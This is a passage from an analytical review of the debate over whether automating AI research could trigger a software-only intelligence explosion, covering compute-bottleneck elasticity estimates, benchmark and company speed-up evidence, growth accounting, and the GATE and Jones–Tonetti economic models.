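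Davidson also argues that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold in studies of manufacturing, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of effort to compute by orders of magnitude. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates of σ also tend to rise over longer periods, as firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days.

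He guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts the maximum speed-up at 30 times or more. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) will rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He wasn't sure whether he disagreed with Erdil and Barnett's conclusion, and their views do look close, since they call a software-only singularity unlikely and his whole range is below 50%.

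#### Small experiments and large ones

Davidson's most interesting argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow, so the assumption that K is fixed no longer holds.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that better software doesn't allow more of them because companies use it to train more capable models. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a strong reply, although growth in the number of researchers could have hidden some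 of the slowdown.

The result of the most direct attempt to measure σ also depends on how important large experiments are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, this suggests that compute can replace researchers fairly easily.

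Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when they use compute itself as the input, so a software-only singularity is possible if r is above 1. They get −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead use the number of near-frontier experiments. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments. A software-only singularity would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have started one by themselves.

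Neither number deserves much confidence. Both are based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI split its 2024 spending between research and training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This meant assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments had stayed constant, which they admit could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

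A shortage of compute could also stop the loop without imposing a maximum speed. If σ is exactly 1, extra effort always helps, but only in proportion to its weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts compute's weight at about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to about a third of their original value. The newer estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall below 1. But if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, as Davidson argues, returns are not reduced.

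### Getting more from the same chips and data

Choosing better experiments is one way around a shortage of compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI does this on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

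Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the 2.3-fold advantage carried over to research at AI companies, a series of experiments would reach a given result in less than half the time on the same chips.

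But final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore reach a given result much sooner, but their final scores have improved more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for invented components and found none, but the experts' submissions contained none either.

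These results are evidence against treating K as fixed, because better judgement seems to get more out of a given amount of compute. They are weaker evidence about large experiments, because every task fits on one chip and has quick, reliable scoring. One researcher Forethought interviewed warned that some methods work only at large scale.

Data might run short too. Erdil's description of the singularity assumes that the supply of data not generated by AI stays roughly fixed. In November 2026 Patel reported on a study in which he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training.

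The improvements came mainly from filtering existing text and generating synthetic text, which is ordinary work for AI researchers and which automated researchers could presumably do too. This ability would help less in fields such as robotics, where someone has to collect data from the physical world.

### Research speed inside the AI companies

In April 2025 Patel quoted a highly paid AI researcher who said AI saved him 24 to 36 hours a week in areas he didn't know well. Erdil was sceptical because he saw no such acceleration in the data. By late 2026 more evidence had come from two leading companies.

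In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can help a great deal with that work without making progress accelerate, so his remark is weak evidence that a self-accelerating loop has started.

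METR estimated a twofold speed-up in progress at Anthropic, most of it due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues, who publish as the AI Futures Project, calculated that AI alone was making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far.

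A speed-up of 1.7 times is compatible with the elasticity Erdil and Barnett borrowed. In the illustration, it takes about 3.4 times the original research effort and is far below the maximum speed-up of five times. A compute bottleneck of this kind would be hard to notice at first, because the early increases in effort bring the largest gains.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the extrapolation assumes that a shortage of compute won't slow the research. METR and Anthropic's own researchers are very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

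## Whether AI's value will come from research or from ordinary work

AI could take over research early and still create most of its economic value through other work. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will always create more value through ordinary work than through research, even after it surpasses people at everything. They accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they think the same AI would add more by doing other jobs.

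### How much growth research has produced

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to research funded by private firms. Public research is only about a quarter of all research, but Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate that it produces a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity. Total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, grew by 0.8% a year, so by that estimate public research adds another 0.2 points.

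| Source of growth | Points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Private research | 0.2 | about a tenth |
| Public research | 0.2 | about a tenth |
| Better management, learning by doing, spread of knowledge and so on | 0.4 | about a fifth |
| More capital per worker | about 0.95 | about half |
| Remainder | about 0.15 | under a tenth |

They check these shares against spending. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research. The two contribute to growth in the same five-to-one ratio, as one would expect if returns to both diminish equally fast.

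They then compare research with labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6% (an elasticity of 0.6). They think this is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research, which would make research's elasticity about 0.12. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. They conclude that AI would create the most value by automating "whatever is being paid the most money". The economy would then be much larger and could reinvest its output, and they think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

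### What happens with many more researchers

The same numbers are also a reason to put the first AI workers into research. A 1% increase in research raises output a fifth as much as a 1% increase in labour, but research employs only a twentieth as many people, so one extra worker adds about four times as much output in research as in an ordinary job. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because research also needs equipment and its benefits take longer to arrive.

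But the advantage shrinks as more workers move into research. If the elasticities stay constant, total output is highest with five workers in ordinary jobs for every one in research. Research's share of the workforce would then be over three times what it is now, but most workers, human or AI, would still be in ordinary jobs. On that assumption, Erdil and Barnett's conclusion holds even if research effort grows many times over.

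The estimates might well change, because they come from decades when all the researchers were people, who take more than twenty years to train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI researchers wouldn't have these limits. Erdil and Barnett themselves expect AI used only for research to add a few percentage points a year to economic growth, several times the 0.4 points that all research has added in the past.

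They reply that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated parts of research without causing an explosion of progress. This is some evidence of bottlenecks, but people still had to do the rest of the work, so we can't infer much from it about what would happen if all of research were automated.

Another objection is that research benefits many people who didn't pay for it, and growth accounting may miss some of those benefits. Erdil and Barnett answer with a calculation that assumes all growth in total factor productivity comes from research. Using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, they get an elasticity of about 0.3 for research, still only half of labour's. The best split would then be two workers in ordinary jobs for every one in research. This is a good answer, though it makes research much more important than the original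 figures did.

This doesn't fully settle how much growth to credit to research. When a firm buys faster computers, growth accounting counts them as capital, even though someone had to invent them. Managers also can't spread a technique before it exists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They estimate the effect of automation rather than research, but most of that automation depended on inventions.

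Research also depends on ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up science mainly by doing the work around it, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. This seems plausible for biology or physics. Because each depends on the other, it is fairly arbitrary to attribute one fifth of long-run growth to research and the rest to other things.

Economic output also isn't the only kind of value. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP, and a government might care more about military research than about cheaper consumer goods.

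### Value and timing

We can't use these estimates of where AI's value will come from to predict when AI will automate research. Suppose that an AI company automates all of its researchers' work in 2028 and uses the resulting models to do accounting, customer service and office administration. Nearly all of its revenue would come from ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett expect, even though AI had automated research first, as others predicted.

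Incentives connect the question of where AI's value will come from to the question of when AI research will be automated. Erdil and Barnett point out that firms capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, so they have less reason to use AI for it. This is convincing for basic science but much less so for AI research. An AI company can keep a better training method secret and use it in every model it sells. AI researchers are also expensive, regulations rarely require a person to do their work, and AI companies know this job better than any other. So they have good reasons to automate it early, even if other jobs are worth far more in total.

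### Where AI companies' revenue comes from

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI companies would make more money from ordinary office tasks than from brilliant models that help scientists. Revenue so far seems to fit that prediction. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was over $40 billion in the summer, according to Financial Times figures relayed by the blogger Simon Willison.

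These totals don't show what customers use the models for, but figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give a partial breakdown. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* put its revenue at $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. The website Mentat calculates that this was about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue, and reports that more than half of Claude Code's revenue came from businesses. Coding's full share was presumably higher, since customers can also write code with Anthropic's other products. Most of this coding is probably ordinary software work, but nobody has published figures that separate it from research.

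Revenue also leaves out the AI that companies use for their own research. Sacra thinks Anthropic's use of its own coding model helped it release products faster. If so, automating internal work raised revenue, but the accounts record the increase as product sales.

### How GATE works

GATE, the economic model that Erdil started, is a more detailed account of how ordinary work could produce very fast growth. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest. The *GATE* paper describes a loop that begins with spending on chips and on research to improve chips and AI software. This determines the stock of effective compute, C:

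change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δC + I × H × S

S is the efficiency of the software, H is the computation a dollar of hardware buys, I is investment in chips minus the extra costs of expanding quickly, and δ is the rate at which chips wear out, about 30% a year. Unlike better hardware, which only helps with new chips, better software also gets more out of every existing chip.

The planner uses some of this compute to train AI. The more training compute, the larger the share of tasks AI can do:

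f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C_T/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated, C_T is the training compute, C₀ is the amount at which automation starts to spread, and C₁ is the amount that automates every task. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in training compute between C₀ and C₁ automates the same additional share of tasks. Running a model for longer can replace some of the training, up to a limit.

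The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The number of workers on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to replace one person. By default, the hardest tasks need about 10²⁴ operations a year per worker, so the starting compute of 10²⁸ operations a year could replace only 10,000 people on those tasks, even if AI were already capable of doing them.

Human and digital workers then produce output together with ordinary capital:

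Y = A × W^(1−α) × K^α

W = [∫(Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, and A is the general level of technology. W combines the work done on all tasks. Lᵢ and Nᵢ are the human and digital workers on task i, and Nᵢ is zero if AI can't do the task. The planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise a typical household's welfare over time, and the new investment starts the loop again.

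The default value of ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. But this matters less than one might expect. Suppose that no tasks are automated at first, that AI then supplies unlimited work on some of them, and that people move freely to the others. With α at its default of 0.35 and capital unchanged, the equations give:

| Share of tasks automated | Combined work, W | Output, Y |
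|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 90% | about 350 | about 45 |

Output nearly doubles when 30% of tasks are automated, before the economy builds any new capital. If that happened over a few years, growth would be far faster than it has ever been.

#### Research in the model

GATE doesn't automate research. All compute goes either to training or to digital workers who produce goods and services, and none goes to AI researchers. Improvements in software come from spending:

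growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

This has the same form as the equation for returns to research effort, but R is dollars of research spending. AI contributes only by making the economy richer, which allows more research spending. The default λ is just 0.14, so making software improve ten times as fast from the same starting point would take about 14 million times as much spending. At the paper's starting level of $5 billion a year, that would cost hundreds of times the world's annual output.

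A software-only singularity is therefore practically impossible in GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025) say in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the whole economy would have to grow by roughly 1,000% a year for software to improve that fast. The model also holds A constant, so AI never invents a better drug or a cheaper way to build houses.

GATE supports only half of Erdil and Barnett's argument. In the model, AI can produce very fast growth just by doing ordinary work. But the model can't show that ordinary work matters more than research, because it doesn't include research done by AI.

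### What the simulations found

In *GATE*'s simulations, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out. Even with modest returns to research, the world builds enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. During that period, the economy grows 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its usual 3%.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that AI can do every task once it has enough compute, and that it can replace people perfectly, even where it would need a robot. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts nearly $20 trillion a year into AI, a fifth of world output, whereas actual spending on AI hardware was about $200 billion. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic and warns against treating any of the outputs as precise predictions.

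Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, later reported even more extreme figures. The optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, and world growth for 2027 was 23%, which they consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner is worth an enormous amount.

They tried to slow growth in the model by changing three assumptions: developers captured less of the value of their research, investors thought automation might stall at 30% of tasks, and workers who lost their jobs to AI couldn't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and exceeded 30% around full automation. The first two changes together reduced initial AI investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output.

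The model's optimal investment in AI is a hundred times what people actually invest. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little, though they admit they can't fully explain the gap. It seems more likely that the model leaves out obstacles investors can see. A gap this large is at least as much a reason to doubt the model as to doubt investors' judgment.

#### What economists made of it

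The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, praised GATE for treating hardware and software differently and for including physical limits and bottlenecks. His main worry was that GATE keeps ρ fixed. An AI that makes experienced staff more productive today might replace or supervise them later, and he thought allowing for such changes could significantly alter the predictions. He also wanted a fuller discussion of the new tasks that automation might create for people.

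Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were more critical of GATE's numbers. Both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell objected that the model treats every pair of tasks, such as trimming hedges and driving buses, as equally substitutable. He said a few tasks with no good substitute could hold back the whole economy. When he chose the slowest settings GATE allowed, growth still reached 10% by 2030, and he argued that such a model should at least allow for growth not taking off. Both still liked GATE as a way for economists and technologists to compare assumptions.

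According to Benzell, GATE's default settings put full automation, including physical work, between 2035 and 2040. That is earlier than Erdil's 2045 date, which covers only remote work, so it is hard to use GATE to defend late dates. If long timelines are right, it is probably because of things GATE leaves out, such as scarce training data, robots and regulation.

### A slower model

Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth from an economic model in which machines do automate research. Machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, and the new ideas lead to more automation. But every task is a potential "weak link", because the tasks that people still do limit total output however much AI produces elsewhere. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very fast while a person still has to decide which matrix to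 invert.

If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These numbers are preliminary. In a version from ten weeks earlier, in January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that growth would eventually reach at least 5% a year in every scenario, but that output in 2040 would be just 4% higher than without the acceleration.

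Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links. Weak links can't be the whole explanation, because GATE includes them too. GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model also differ in how fast AI automates the remaining tasks. In GATE, the pace depends on compute, which the model's planner expands enormously. Jones and Tonetti base the pace on American history since 1950. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

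Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism. In the fastest scenario it discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Whether it does depends partly on how soon AI takes over AI research. If that happens within a few years, AI could then learn the remaining tasks much faster than machines did in the past, and seventy years of history would be a poor guide to the pace.
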